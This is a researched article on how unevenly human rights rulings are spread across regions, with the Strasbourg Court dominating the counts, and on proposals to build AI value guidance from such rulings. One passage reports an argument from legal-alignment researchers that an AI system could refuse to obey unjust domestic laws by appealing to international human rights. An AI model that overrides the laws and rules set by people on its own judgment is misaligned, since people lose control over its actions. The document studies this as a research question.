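# The uneven geography of human rights rulings and its effect on AI guidance

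## The bodies that interpret human rights law, and the regions they cover

Human rights treaties are agreements in which states promise to respect certain rights of the people under their authority, such as freedom from torture or the right to a fair trial. Most are short, typically with articles of a few sentences that are general enough for governments with very different legal traditions to sign. Courts and expert committees that hear complaints against states add the detail later. A decision by one of these bodies on a complaint is a ruling, whether or not it binds the state. Rulings and official interpretations together make up a treaty's jurisprudence, which establishes what each right means in practice. Some researchers propose that AI systems take their values from this jurisprudence, so who writes it and which countries it covers matter for AI too.

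### Why the text needs an interpreter

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, protects freedom of expression (text reproduced by the Australian Human Rights Commission). The Covenant is a 1966 UN treaty that 175 states had joined by March 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). The article's first two paragraphs give everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, in any medium and across borders. The third lets states restrict expression, but only where the restrictions "are provided by law and are necessary" to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

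A government that jails a critic can usually point to a statute and claim that public order required the jailing. Whether the claim succeeds depends on what "law" and "necessary" mean, and Article 19 defines neither. The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant, defined both in *General comment No. 34* (2011). A "law" must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it must not give officials unfettered discretion. Traditional, religious and other customary law does not qualify. A "necessary" restriction must pass a proportionality test. It must be able to achieve its protective purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and be in proportion to the interest at stake. The state has the burden of proof, and must identify the precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat.

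In two complaints against Canada, the Committee had to decide whether a restriction was necessary, and a lawyer could have argued either side of each case from that word alone. In the first, shopkeepers challenged Quebec's ban on commercial advertising in English, adopted to protect French. The Committee found the ban unnecessary because Quebec could have protected French in ways that did not restrict anyone's expression. In the second, a teacher complained about being moved to a non-teaching post after publishing material hostile to a religious community. The Committee accepted the restriction as necessary to protect schoolchildren of that faith.

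Two bodies may also interpret the same word differently. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are "necessary in a democratic society", which is close to the Covenant's wording. But the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or some latitude to judge whether a restriction is needed. A 2013 protocol to the Convention affirmed this doctrine, according to the foreword to Almutawa and Magliveras's *A Comparison of the European, Inter-American, African and Arab Human Rights Courts* (2025). The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the doctrine for Article 19, saying that the scope of the freedom "is not to be assessed by reference to a 'margin of appreciation'". The Committee asks whether the state has proved that the restriction was necessary, while the European judges ask, roughly, whether the state's view fell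 within an acceptable range. The two bodies could therefore reach different conclusions on the same facts.

### Who can complain, and what they get

All the international bodies require a person to try the remedies available at home first, appealing until the claim can go no further. As humanrights.ch explains, this is because international bodies supplement national institutions and should step in only when those have failed to resolve the violation. For UN complaints, FIDH's *Who can receive a complaint?* notes that the rule does not apply when domestic remedies are unduly prolonged or clearly ineffective, though mere doubt about them is not enough. In practice, rulings come from disputes that somebody had the time and money to take through the national courts.

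**The Strasbourg Court.** The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, France, applies the European Convention in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Access is simpler than in the other regional systems. *A schematic comparison of regional human rights systems*, by Heyns, Padilla and Zwaak, sets out the rules of the three systems as they stood at the end of 2005. In Europe, any individual, group or non-governmental organisation that claims to be the victim of a violation can apply directly to the Court, and since 1998 applicants have not had to go through a commission first. States can also bring cases against each other. The Court's judgment declares whether a violation occurred, binds the losing state, and can award "just satisfaction", usually money. A committee of the member governments monitors compliance.

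**The Inter-American Commission and Court.** Complaints in the Americas go first to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, DC, and may then go to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in Costa Rica. Any person, group or organisation can petition the Commission, whether or not they are the victim. The Commission reports on whether the state violated a right and makes recommendations, which are not binding in the way a judgment is. Only the Commission or a state can refer a case to the Court, whose judgments are binding and can order compensation and other reparations. According to Heyns and colleagues, the Commission has referred cases to the Court as standard practice since 2001.

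The Inter-American Court can hear cases only against states that have ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and accepted the Court's jurisdiction. At the end of 2005, this covered 21 of the 35 members of the Organization of American States. The Inter-American Commission also applies an older text, the American Declaration of 1948, so it can examine complaints against members that never joined the Convention, the most populous of which is the United States.

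The African Commission and the African Court both apply the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981. The Commission opened in 1987 and has its seat in Banjul, in The Gambia. The Charter does not define who may send the Commission a complaint, or "communication", and the Commission accepts them from any person, group or organisation. It publishes findings and sometimes recommendations, neither of them binding. Before publishing, it needs permission from the Assembly of the African Union, which consists of the continent's heads of state and government. The Assembly normally grants this, but Heyns and colleagues record a delay in 2004, when Zimbabwe's government complained that it had not had the chance to answer a fact-finding report about the country. The Assembly gave permission in January 2005.

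The African Court issues binding judgments and can order a state to remedy or compensate a violation, but access to it is limited. Of the 34 states that had ratified the protocol creating the Court by 2025, only seven allowed individuals and non-governmental organisations to apply to it directly, according to the foreword to Almutawa and Magliveras. Five others, including Tunisia, had given that permission and then withdrawn it. For everyone else, a case reaches the Court only if the Commission or a state brings it. The Commission is open to almost anyone on the continent, but it cannot bind governments.

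**The UN treaty bodies.** A treaty body is a committee of independent experts that monitors how states carry out a UN human rights treaty they have joined. Those states elect its members. Eight of these committees can consider individual complaints, according to the ISHR Academy's *Individual communications*, a training guide for human rights advocates. They cover racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, children, disability and enforced disappearance. Anyone who claims to be a victim can complain, or a third party can do so with the victim's written consent.

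People can use this route only if their state has accepted the complaints procedure as well as the treaty itself. For the Covenant, that means joining a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. UN Geneva put the number of parties to the Protocol at 116 in March 2026. The other 59 parties to the Covenant have promised to respect its rights, but their inhabitants cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee about violations.

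The UN Human Rights Committee's rulings on complaints are called Views, and their legal status is disputed. The Committee's *General Comment No. 33* (2009) gives the fullest account. In it, the Committee concedes that it is not, as such, a judicial body when it handles complaints, but it calls its Views "an authoritative determination" by the organ that the Covenant itself charges with interpretation. It argues that states must cooperate with it in good faith, and when it finds a violation it asks the state to report within 180 days on what it has done. Not all governments accept the Committee's description of its own authority. The same document records that some states have rejected Views in whole or in part, and that most have no legislation giving Views effect in their own legal systems.

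ISHR Academy says more bluntly that there is no way to enforce the decisions or penalise a state that ignores them. In its example, a January 2025 ruling, the Committee found that Australia had arbitrarily detained asylum seekers, including children, in facilities on Nauru. Advocates are still pressing Australia to evacuate people and pay compensation.

Treaty bodies also publish General Comments, such as *General comment No. 34* on freedom of expression, which interpret a right without being tied to any one case. Alston (2024), a casebook on human rights law, lists adopting them as a separate function of the Human Rights Committee, alongside its work on complaints and on states' periodic reports. A General Comment doesn't settle a dispute or require any state to pay anything, but it explains the right to every state in the Covenant, including the 59 that accept no complaints. It also gathers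 scattered rulings into general rules. The footnotes to No. 34 cite the Committee's own Views, its earlier General Comments and its observations on states' reports. Coliver, in *Article 19*, a commentary written as the Committee finished No. 34, expected it to carry strong weight before courts and tribunals, and to matter especially in the Middle East and Asia, where no regional body rules on complaints. The African Commission also issues General Comments.

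### The map of coverage

A state's continent is a poor guide to which regional body can hear a person's complaint against it. The table shows which body is open to such complaints for each group of states, and the most a person can obtain from it.

| Complaint against | Regional body | Most it can deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe members, including Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan | Strasbourg Court | Binding judgment on a direct application |
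| States in the Americas that accept the Inter-American Court | Inter-American Commission, then Court | Binding judgment, if the Commission or a state refers the case |
| United States, Canada | Inter-American Commission | Recommendations |
| The seven African states that allow direct applications | African Commission or African Court | Binding judgment on a direct application |
| Most other African states, including Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt and Algeria | African Commission | Findings and recommendations; a judgment only if the state has joined the Court and the Commission or another state brings the case |
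| Russia, Belarus | None | – |
| The rest of Asia, including the Arab states east of Suez, Israel and Iran | None | – |
| Australia, New Zealand, Pacific islands | None | – |

Most of the people in the empty rows live in Asia. Gunawan, in *No Court, No Remedy*, puts its population at about 4.8 billion, nearly 59 percent of humanity, and calls it the only major region without a region-wide human rights court. But the usual definition of Asia includes Türkiye, Cyprus and the three Caucasus states, which are under the European Court of Human Rights. They have a little over 100 million inhabitants, which leaves some 4.7 billion Asians with no regional court. China and India account for about 2.8 billion of these, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Japan have more than 100 million each. Southeast Asia has an intergovernmental human rights commission, but it takes no individual complaints.

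Regional human rights coverage in the Middle East and North Africa divides at Suez. Egypt, the most populous Arab country, falls under the African Charter, as do Libya, Tunisia and Algeria. Morocco is the exception in North Africa because it rejoined the African Union in 2017 without ratifying the Charter. East of Suez, no regional human rights court operates. The League of Arab States adopted a statute for an Arab Court of Human Rights in 2014, but too few states have ratified it for the court to exist.

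Coverage in Europe is incomplete too. Belarus never joined the Council of Europe, and Russia left it in 2022, which removed well over 100 million people from the Strasbourg Court's future jurisdiction.

In regions where no regional body can rule on human rights complaints, the UN committees are the only international bodies that can, and only if the state concerned has agreed. Some Asian states have agreed, and *General comment No. 34* cites several Human Rights Committee Views against South Korea, as well as others against Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. In one South Korean case, the Committee held that national security did not justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute. But India has not joined the Optional Protocol and China has not ratified the Covenant, so no one can bring a case against either before the Committee.

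Heyns and colleagues put the African system in the first column of their comparison and the European system in the last, reversing the usual order, to emphasise that none of the three regional systems necessarily sets the norm. Most published rulings, however, come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, so a simple collection of them will be weighted towards Europe. This matters when developers use rulings to write AI guidance, the material that steers how a model behaves: written principles, training rubrics, evaluation sets and the documents supplied when it answers. Would a model built on such guidance treat the Strasbourg Court's reading of a right as the general one, even for a user in India or Nigeria? And how far can the African Commission and the UN treaty bodies, which cover many more people but have less legal force, correct for that?

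## How many rulings each region has produced

In 2025 the Strasbourg Court delivered 914 judgments and the African Court delivered 22. The Inter-American Court delivered 38 in 2024. The table lists these counts with each body's total since it began, its backlog and the number of people it covers. A body may have published a figure that the table marks "Missing".

| Body | Rulings in one year | Rulings since it began | Pending | States covered | People covered | Rulings a year per 10 million people |
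| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strasbourg Court | 914 (2025) | about 28,600 | 53,450 applications | 46 | about 700 million | 13.1 |
| Inter-American Court | 38 (2024) | missing; 398 cases completed | 63 cases | 20 | over 600 million | 0.6 |
| African Court | 22 (2025) | 280 | 92 cases | 34 | about 1 billion | 0.2 |
| African Commission | missing | missing | missing | 54 | about 1.5 billion | missing |
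| Human Rights Committee | missing | missing | missing | 116 | missing | missing |

Relative to population, the Strasbourg Court delivers about 20 times as many judgments as the Inter-American Court and about 60 times as many as the African Court.

Most of the Strasbourg row comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). The total since 1959 combines about 19,500 judgments to the end of 2016, from the Court's *Overview 1959-2016*, with the 9,135 it delivered from 2017 to 2025. This is consistent with the figure of 26,000 in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *65 Years of Protecting Human Rights and Freedoms in Europe*, which marked an anniversary in April 2024. The rate per ten million people is slightly too high because the 914 judgments include those against Russia, a former member, but the population of 700 million excludes Russians. Including them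 would lower the rate to about 11.

The Inter-American figures come from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Of the 38 judgments, 31 decided cases and seven clarified earlier judgments, though the president's foreword gives the total as 37. The Court received 461 cases from 1979 to the end of 2024, and 63 were still pending, which leaves 398 completed. The total number of judgments must be higher, since a case can produce more than one.

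The Inter-American Court's output is small partly because few complaints get past the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Commission received almost 2,900 petitions in 2024, according to Caballero (2025) in *Palabras del Comisionado José Luis Caballero, presidente de la CIDH*. It sent 26 cases to the Court that year. The Commission's merits reports are also rulings, and it lists 156 published ones.

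The judgment counts in the African row come from the African Court's *Statistics Graph*, an online page that the Court updates during the year. The page lists another 16 judgments for the first part of 2026, bringing the total to 296. The number of pending cases is also a 2026 figure, from a separate Court dashboard. The population figures for the two African bodies are rough sums of national estimates.

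Counts are missing for the African Commission and the Human Rights Committee, the two bodies that might correct a European skew. The missing counts are unlikely to change the overall picture, because the two bodies would need to have issued more than 27,000 rulings between them to bring Strasbourg's share of the total below half. That isn't plausible for bodies whose members serve part-time.

The table also leaves out subregional courts, which matter in Africa. The Community Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) hears human rights complaints from people in its member states. According to The Conclave's *ECOWAS Court highlights judicial outlook, reinforces commitment to regional justice*, it had delivered 487 judgments by the end of July 2025, including 42 in the first seven months of that year. That is almost twice as many as the African Court delivered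 in the whole year. A developer who checked only the African Court would miss most of Africa's binding rulings. Even with the ECOWAS Court included, Strasbourg accounts for about 96 percent of the four courts' combined output.

### What counts as a ruling

The courts count different things. In 2025 the Strasbourg Court disposed of 38,573 applications. It declared 28,589 inadmissible, mostly through single judges, and struck out nearly 3,000 more, many after a settlement. Only 7,011 ended in a judgment. Because the Court often decides similar applications together, those 7,011 applications produced 914 judgments.

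Secondary sources sometimes confuse applications with judgments. ECHR Blog's *ECHR Facts and Figures 1959-2020* (2021) reported that around 50,000 applications had ended in a judgment, but the European Court of Human Rights had delivered only about 23,300 judgments by then. Using the larger figure as the number of judgments more than doubles the actual count.

The African Court's total, by contrast, includes cases that the judges turned away. Of its 296 judgments, 107 decided only whether the Court had jurisdiction or could admit the application. Another 157 decided whether the state had violated a right, and the rest dealt with reparations, review or interpretation. In the interview *20 years of the African Court*, Alice Banens of Amnesty International gave a similar figure of just over 150 cases heard on the merits. Strasbourg's 914 judgments leave out nearly all such dismissals, so counting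 both courts the same way would widen the gap between them.

Of the 914 Strasbourg judgments, 816 found at least one violation, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026). If a model were trained only on judgments, complaints would succeed in about nine out of ten of its examples. Yet the Court rejected, without a judgment, about three quarters of the applications it decided that year.

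### Volume and new interpretation

Most Strasbourg judgments apply rules that the Court settled in earlier cases. Three-judge committees delivered 622 of the 914 judgments in 2025, covering 5,985 of the 7,011 applications. Under Article 28 of the European Convention, a committee can decide the merits of a case only if the question is already the subject of "well-established case-law" and all three judges agree. Otherwise, the case goes to a Chamber of seven judges. Chambers delivered 286 judgments in 2025. The remaining six came from the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which takes the cases that raise the most serious questions of interpretation.

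A committee judgment is therefore supposed to apply an existing interpretation of a right, not develop a new one. Typically the Court has already found that some practice violates the Convention, such as holding prisoners in overcrowded cells, and the committee applies that finding to more people with the same complaint. The judgment matters a great deal to those applicants, who may receive compensation, but it adds almost nothing to the case law except another example of how to apply a known rule.

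Changes in annual output also come mainly from the committees. The number of judgments fell 17 percent, from 1,102 in 2024 to 914 in 2025. Chamber judgments rose slightly, from 283 to 286, so nearly all of the fall was in committee judgments. A large part of the reason was that committees decided 1,100 high-priority applications against Russia in 2025, down from 5,298 in 2024. The number of applications that end in a judgment varies even more. It rose from 1,927 in 2016 to 15,595 in 2017 and fell to 2,739 in 2018, while the number of judgments stayed close to 1,000 each year. Most of the 2017 peak came from one Grand Chamber judgment, *Burmych and Others v. Ukraine*, which disposed of more than 12,000 applications about unpaid domestic court awards.

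The Court's backlog also consists mostly of repeat complaints. At the end of 2025, 30,047 of the 53,450 pending applications (56 percent) were in the fifth of the Court's seven priority categories, which is for complaints that repeat an issue from an earlier leading judgment.

The member governments, who monitor compliance with judgments, make a similar distinction. They class a case as "leading" if it reveals a new problem that the state must fix with general measures, such as a change in the law, and as "repetitive" if it concerns a problem they already know about. According to the press report *Romania manages to close ‘repetitive’ European court rulings*, states had yet to fully implement 3,889 cases at the end of 2025, of which 1,162 (30 percent) were leading. Of the 949 cases the governments closed during the year, 194 (20 percent) were leading.

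These two ways of sorting give similar results. Chambers and the Grand Chamber delivered 32 percent of the 2025 judgments, and leading cases make up between 20 and 30 percent of the judgments under supervision. Both figures probably overstate how many judgments develop the law. Chambers also decide cases under settled rules, for example when the facts are complicated, and a leading case may reveal a problem that is new in one country but that the Court has already ruled on in another.

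Since 2021 the Court has identified applications that it expects to have an "impact" because they could change national law or practice or raise a core legal issue. In 2025, 42 of these applications ended in a judgment. This figure omits important cases in the Court's top three priority categories, so the number of significant judgments is higher. The Court also publishes a yearly volume on its most significant cases, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *The Court publishes its 2025 Annual report* (2026). A developer who wanted the Court's interpretations without the repetitive cases could start with that volume.

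Excluding the committee judgments, which cover repetitive cases, reduces Europe's per-person lead over the Inter-American Court from about 20 times to about eight. Strasbourg delivered 292 other judgments in 2025, or 4.2 per ten million people, while the Inter-American Court's 31 decisions on the merits in 2024 come to 0.5 per ten million. The same adjustment is harder for the whole period since 1959, because committees have been able to deliver such judgments only since 2010. If between a fifth and a third of all Strasbourg judgments were leading cases, they would number between 5,700 and 9,500. The lower figure is about 14 times the number of cases the Inter-American Court has completed.

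The Inter-American and African Courts sort their judgments by type and do not publish a count of leading cases. A court with a low total may still produce many new interpretations, because many of its cases may raise new questions. For example, in a December 2025 ruling listed by the legal database GhaLII, the African Court found that the absence of a constitutional court violated the right to a fair trial. It ordered the state to bring one into operation and awarded 1,000 Tunisian dinars. A ruling like this adds more to the meaning of a right than a hundred committee judgments about overcrowded cells, but a raw count includes it as only one judgment.

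### Which states the cases concern

"European" rulings mainly concern countries outside Western Europe. At the end of 2025, Türkiye accounted for 18,450 of the applications pending at the European Court of Human Rights (34.5 percent), Russia for 7,200 and Ukraine for 4,000, together 55 percent of the total. Poland, Italy, Greece, Romania, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Slovenia came next. The other 37 states, including France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, shared the remaining 15 percent. Russia is still on the list because the Court continues to decide complaints about events from before its jurisdiction over the country ended.

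According to Agos' *Türkiye filed the most rights violation applications to the ECHR in 2025*, more than 80 percent of the applications against Turkey come from detentions, arrests and trials that followed the attempted coup of July 2016. The number of applications is still growing. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey tops ECtHR docket with 23,050 pending applications* gave the total of 23,050 for the end of May 2026, citing the Court's data.

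Pending applications are a poor guide to the content of the case law, however, because the Court may reject them or decide thousands at once. Türkiye had more than a third of the backlog in 2025 but was the respondent in only 74 of the 914 judgments, about 8 percent. Ukraine and Russia each had more judgments finding a violation than Türkiye did. The United Kingdom had 10 judgments, and the Court found a violation in four of them, according to the British Institute of Human Rights' *Council of Europe statistics in 2025*.

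The long-run record of judgments is the better measure, and it tilts less towards the east. From 1959 to 2019, Türkiye accounted for 16 percent of judgments, Russia for 12 percent and Italy for 11 percent, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Overview 1959-2019*. Romania, Ukraine and Poland followed with 5 to 7 percent each. Türkiye, Russia, Romania, Ukraine, Poland, Bulgaria and Hungary together accounted for about 52 percent. Italy and France together accounted for about 15 percent, and Greece was the only other Western European state above 4.5 percent.

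The people in these cases are often Turkish detainees or Russian prisoners, whose circumstances may resemble those of complainants in Africa or Asia more than those of someone in Denmark. A corpus of Strasbourg rulings therefore has a wider range of facts than the word "European" suggests. But judges elected for the Council of Europe's member states decide all of these cases under the same Convention and doctrines, so any European skew in how they interpret a right would be present in a judgment against Türkiye as much as in one against France.

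The other two courts have similar concentrations. Of the 63 cases pending before the Inter-American Court at the end of 2024, 16 were against Venezuela and 12 against Nicaragua, together 44 percent. Argentina had nine and Peru eight. Venezuela is not among the 20 states in the table. It renounced the American Convention in 2012, and whether the Court can judge later events there remains in dispute. The Court's 2024 judgments were spread more widely, across 12 states, with seven for Ecuador, six for Colombia and five for Brazil.

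The African Court's record is the most concentrated of the three. Tanzania has been a respondent in 156 of the Court's 375 applications, or 42 percent, although it has less than 5 percent of Africa's people. Benin follows with 44, Côte d'Ivoire with 41, Tunisia with 40 and Mali with 37. Of the 283 applications the Court has finished, Tanzania was a respondent in 144, just over half. No state has had a comparable long-run share of Strasbourg's judgments; Türkiye's was 16 percent.

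Some of the continent's largest countries have faced few applications or none. Nigeria, with more than 220 million people, South Africa and Kenya have each been respondents in two, and Algeria in one. Ethiopia and Egypt have never ratified the Court's protocol and do not appear. So much of what the African Court has said about rights comes from complaints against one East African state and a few in West and North Africa. Individuals brought 92 percent of the applications, so the distribution mostly reflects which governments let their people apply directly. Four of the five most frequent respondents have since withdrawn that permission, and new applications fell from 66 in 2019 to eight in 2025.

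Rulings are also concentrated by subject. The right to a fair trial is the leading theme in 204 of the African Court's cases, more than half. In Strasbourg it accounted for almost 40 percent of all violations found by 2020, according to ECHR Blog. Much of both courts' work therefore concerns how states run their own courts, such as whether a defendant had a lawyer or how long a trial took. Rulings on speech, privacy or religion bear more directly on what an AI system should write, but they are a much smaller part of the total than the headline counts suggest.

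## The case for building AI guidance on human rights rulings

AI developers mostly write the rules for a model's values themselves, then have people or other models rate its answers against those rules. Several groups of researchers would rather start from human rights, but they differ on how much of human rights law to use. Some rely only on the texts of declarations and treaties, which most governments have endorsed in some form. Others also want to use rulings, most of which come from the European Court of Human Rights.

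### Rights as common ground

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue that most research on fairness in AI comes from Western institutions, uses Western data and addresses Western injustices, yet companies deploy the resulting systems all over the world. The values of the place where engineers build a system shape it for everyone else, they say, and the people affected have little chance to object. They call this "value imposition" and propose human rights as a remedy. Their proposal is therefore a response to regional skew, which is also the main objection to using the rulings.

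The remedy depends on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for different reasons. One person may oppose torture on religious grounds and another because a government that tortures could torture anyone, but both can accept a system that respects the ban on torture. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite work that finds support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. They also point out that indigenous movements and protesters in the Arab Spring claimed these rights for themselves. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, had members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union as well as the Western powers. Many newly independent states then contributed to the two UN covenants of 1966.

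Proponents concede that Western governments have sometimes used human rights as a political weapon, but reply that anti-colonial movements used the same language against those governments and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions. They also present rights as a minimum that communities can add to, rather than a complete ethics.

All of this is evidence of support for the idea of human rights and for the main texts. Someone who demanded free speech in Cairo in 2011 did not thereby accept any court's definition of a "necessary" restriction. Prabhakaran and colleagues work from the Universal Declaration and mention the Strasbourg Court as a way of enforcing duties, not as a source of values. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) makes a more legal case, arguing that human rights law applies across countries and has legal weight and procedures that abstract ethical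 principles lack.

### From texts to rulings

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, make the proposal that depends most on rulings. They want every AI system, whatever its task, to respect limits based on negative rights. These rights, such as the rights to life, to property and not to be tortured, protect people from interference. The proposal leaves out positive rights, such as a right to health care, because providing those is naturally the state's job and governments agree less about them.

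Proponents of this approach accept that human rights charters are vague, so they define the content of a right by what a court would decide. On this view, an act accords with human rights if and only if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. The adjudicator asks which rights are relevant, whether the act interferes with them, and whether the interference has a legal justification. An AI system would have to predict the adjudicator's judgment before acting.

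Building AI guidance on human rights rulings turns human rights into a machine learning task. The input is a description of the planned action and its circumstances, and the output is an expected penalty that reflects how likely a violation is and how serious it would be. The system blocks any plan whose penalty is above a threshold. For other plans, it subtracts the penalty from the reward for completing the task.

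The size of the penalty depends on the reward. Suppose a system can earn at most *R* from its task, and its developers will tolerate a violation with probability *r* at most. A plan that carries a probability *q* of a violation has an expected value of at most *R* − *qP*, where *P* is the penalty. If *P* = *R*/*r*, this value is negative whenever *q* is larger than *r*, so the system would do better to do nothing. For a tolerance of one in a thousand, the penalty has to be a thousand times the best possible reward. (Bajgar and Horenovsky give the penalty as *R*/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the system respects the right. This looks like a slip, because a *p* close to 1 would make the penalty barely larger than the reward.)

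Court rulings are useful training data for this task because each one pairs a set of facts with a decision on whether someone violated a right. Bajgar and Horenovsky name only one human rights court as a source, the Strasbourg Court. They say it had delivered more than 60,000 judgments, which is over twice the true number at the time. The database they cite also holds other kinds of documents, which may explain the difference.

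Bajgar and Horenovsky do not think rulings are enough by themselves, and would add direct human feedback, statutes, legal commentary and general text. The defendants in court cases are mainly people, companies and governments, so the cases may not cover the ways an AI system could violate a right. Judges also often state the facts in a way that already leans towards the outcome. Critics raised a related problem with an early system that predicted Strasbourg decisions, because it worked from material that the Court had released along with the decision.

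The full design would not give any existing court the last word. States would agree on a new convention on AI, and a hierarchy of commissions, possibly with national bodies at the bottom, would interpret it. Strasbourg's rulings would be an early source of examples, but the new system could overrule them. Nobody has set up such a system, so a developer trying the idea today would have to use existing rulings.

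### Public law against private rules

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Its main argument is that in a democracy, legislators answer to voters, courts give reasons for their decisions, and the public can watch and take part, whereas AI companies choose the principles for their models largely in private, and few give the public any meaningful say.

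They also argue that law is more detailed than a developer's document, which may tell a model to "uphold fairness" and add a few short scenarios. Courts have had to decide what fairness requires in thousands of real disputes, and each decision makes the rule more precise. Courts also have methods, such as the proportionality test, for handling conflicts between values. Rulings have these advantages more than declarations do. The Universal Declaration, for example, lists rights but doesn't apply them to a dispute or explain how to weigh one against another.

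Most of the argument concerns law in general, but Kolt and colleagues turn to human rights when they ask whether an AI system should obey unjust laws. They say it clearly should not obey those that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. But a system that chose for itself which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, so it would need a standard from outside the national legal system. They suggest that one possible response is to align the system with the universal human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them. They give this idea a single sentence and cite other researchers for it, including Bajgar and Horenovsky.

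In practice this kind of check needs jurisprudence. A model with only the text of the Covenant's Article 19 could accept whatever statute a government cited for jailing a critic. *General comment No. 34* would let it check whether the statute meets the UN Human Rights Committee's definition of a law. But people most need an outside check where their own courts are weak, and many of them live in countries where no international body can hear their complaints. For those countries the model would have to rely on General Comments or on rulings about other places.

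The argument from legitimacy is also weaker for people outside a court's jurisdiction. Kolt and colleagues tie it to democratic societies under the rule of law, where the people bound by the rules have some part in making them. Europeans have at least an indirect part in making the Strasbourg Court's rules, but Indians and Nigerians have none. Part of the argument still applies to them, because the Court publishes its reasons and they can read and dispute them.

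### An experiment with the Universal Declaration

In July 2026 three Google researchers, one of whom led the 2022 paper on rights as common ground, described an early test of human rights as a training signal. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) used 100 simulated cases in which an AI agent had failed at a task. Two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, assessed each failure under two sets of categories. One was the researchers' own human rights taxonomy, built from the Universal Declaration and core human rights principles. The other was AIR 2024, a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from eight government policies and 16 corporate guidelines.

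In one case, a user asks a patent assistant to check whether anyone has already described a new self-locking surgical suture. The agent misses a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the user can patent the design. Raters spotted the mistake under both taxonomies, but their feedback differed. Using AIR 2024, they treated it as a problem of advice in a heavily regulated industry and said the agent should call its findings preliminary, add disclaimers and tell the user to see a patent attorney. With the human rights taxonomy, they were concerned that a patent on a medical device could keep affordable treatment from patients, which affects the right to health. They said the agent should suggest consulting clinical, toxicological and legal experts and consider humanitarian licensing or a patent pool.

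The example shows that a rater's feedback depends heavily on the categories it receives, and that the human rights categories drew attention to people outside the conversation. It is weaker evidence that human rights make a better training target. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and their article does not report how often the two taxonomies produced different feedback. The raters only assessed failures, so the test does not show how an agent would behave after training on that feedback. As the researchers describe it, neither set of feedback addresses the actual failure, which was that the agent did not search Japanese sources carefully enough.

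The experiment used no rulings. The Universal Declaration mentions health and medical care but not patent pools, so the rater must have linked patent pools to health using what it had learned in training. Even a method that relies only on a text needs an interpreter, which in this case was a commercial language model.

Vazquez Llorente and colleagues see a role for rulings when rights conflict. They write that no single document can settle such conflicts and that different legal cultures will set different priorities. They suggest rules that stop an agent from balancing the rights by itself and direct it to jurisprudence or to frameworks that fit the context and culture. They do not say whose jurisprudence the agent should use, which is the hardest part of the question for an agent working in a country without a regional court.

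### How a ruling gets into a model

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. According to Kolt and colleagues, these collections contain extensive case law, legislation and legal treatises, so rulings can get in without anyone deciding to include them. The Strasbourg Court will probably influence the model more than the African Court because it has issued far more rulings, and news reports and commentary add to its influence. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares training data to precedent, since past text constrains what a model is likely to write much as past cases constrain a judge. But a lawyer weighs a precedent by which court decided it and whom it binds, while a model in pretraining mostly responds to how often a pattern appears. Developers can repeat or add chosen texts to change the balance, though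 changes at this stage may cost far more than later ones.

Language models do gain some understanding of rights from general text. Bajgar and Horenovsky asked GPT-3, an early large language model, about a recommender system that steers people towards conspiracy videos because believers are easier to predict. Its output identified the plan as a violation of the right to freedom of thought. They did not claim that the model could do this reliably.

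After pretraining, developers can teach a model how to behave with a method called constitutional AI. The model compares draft answers against a list of written principles, and training favours the answers that fit the list better. A ruling affects this list only if a drafter reads it, or a summary of it, and turns it into a principle. For example, a drafter writing about government restrictions on speech who used the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* might write that the government must prove a restriction necessary. A drafter who used Strasbourg judgments might add that national authorities have some latitude to decide this. A reader couldn't tell which body either sentence came from, because both would look like neutral statements of human rights law.

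**Training rubrics.** A rubric is a scoring guide that a person or a model uses to rate answers during training. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues include two ideas from human rights practice in theirs. One is vulnerability, which calls for extra caution when an action could harm disadvantaged people. The other is irremediability, or whether the harm would be impossible to undo. Money can usually make up for a financial error but not for a death. Rulings can also serve as worked examples for the rater, as Bajgar and Horenovsky propose. A developer who did this would need to add failed complaints, which are rare among Strasbourg judgments.

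Developers use evaluation sets, which are fixed sets of questions, to compare versions of a model. They tend to keep the version that scores well, so the questions affect the model indirectly. *UDHRBench* (2026) uses other models to judge answers against the Universal Declaration, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise a violation in a described situation and connect it to the relevant law. The second kind of test needs an answer key, and whoever writes it has to decide, for example, whether a case set in Lagos should lead to the African Charter.

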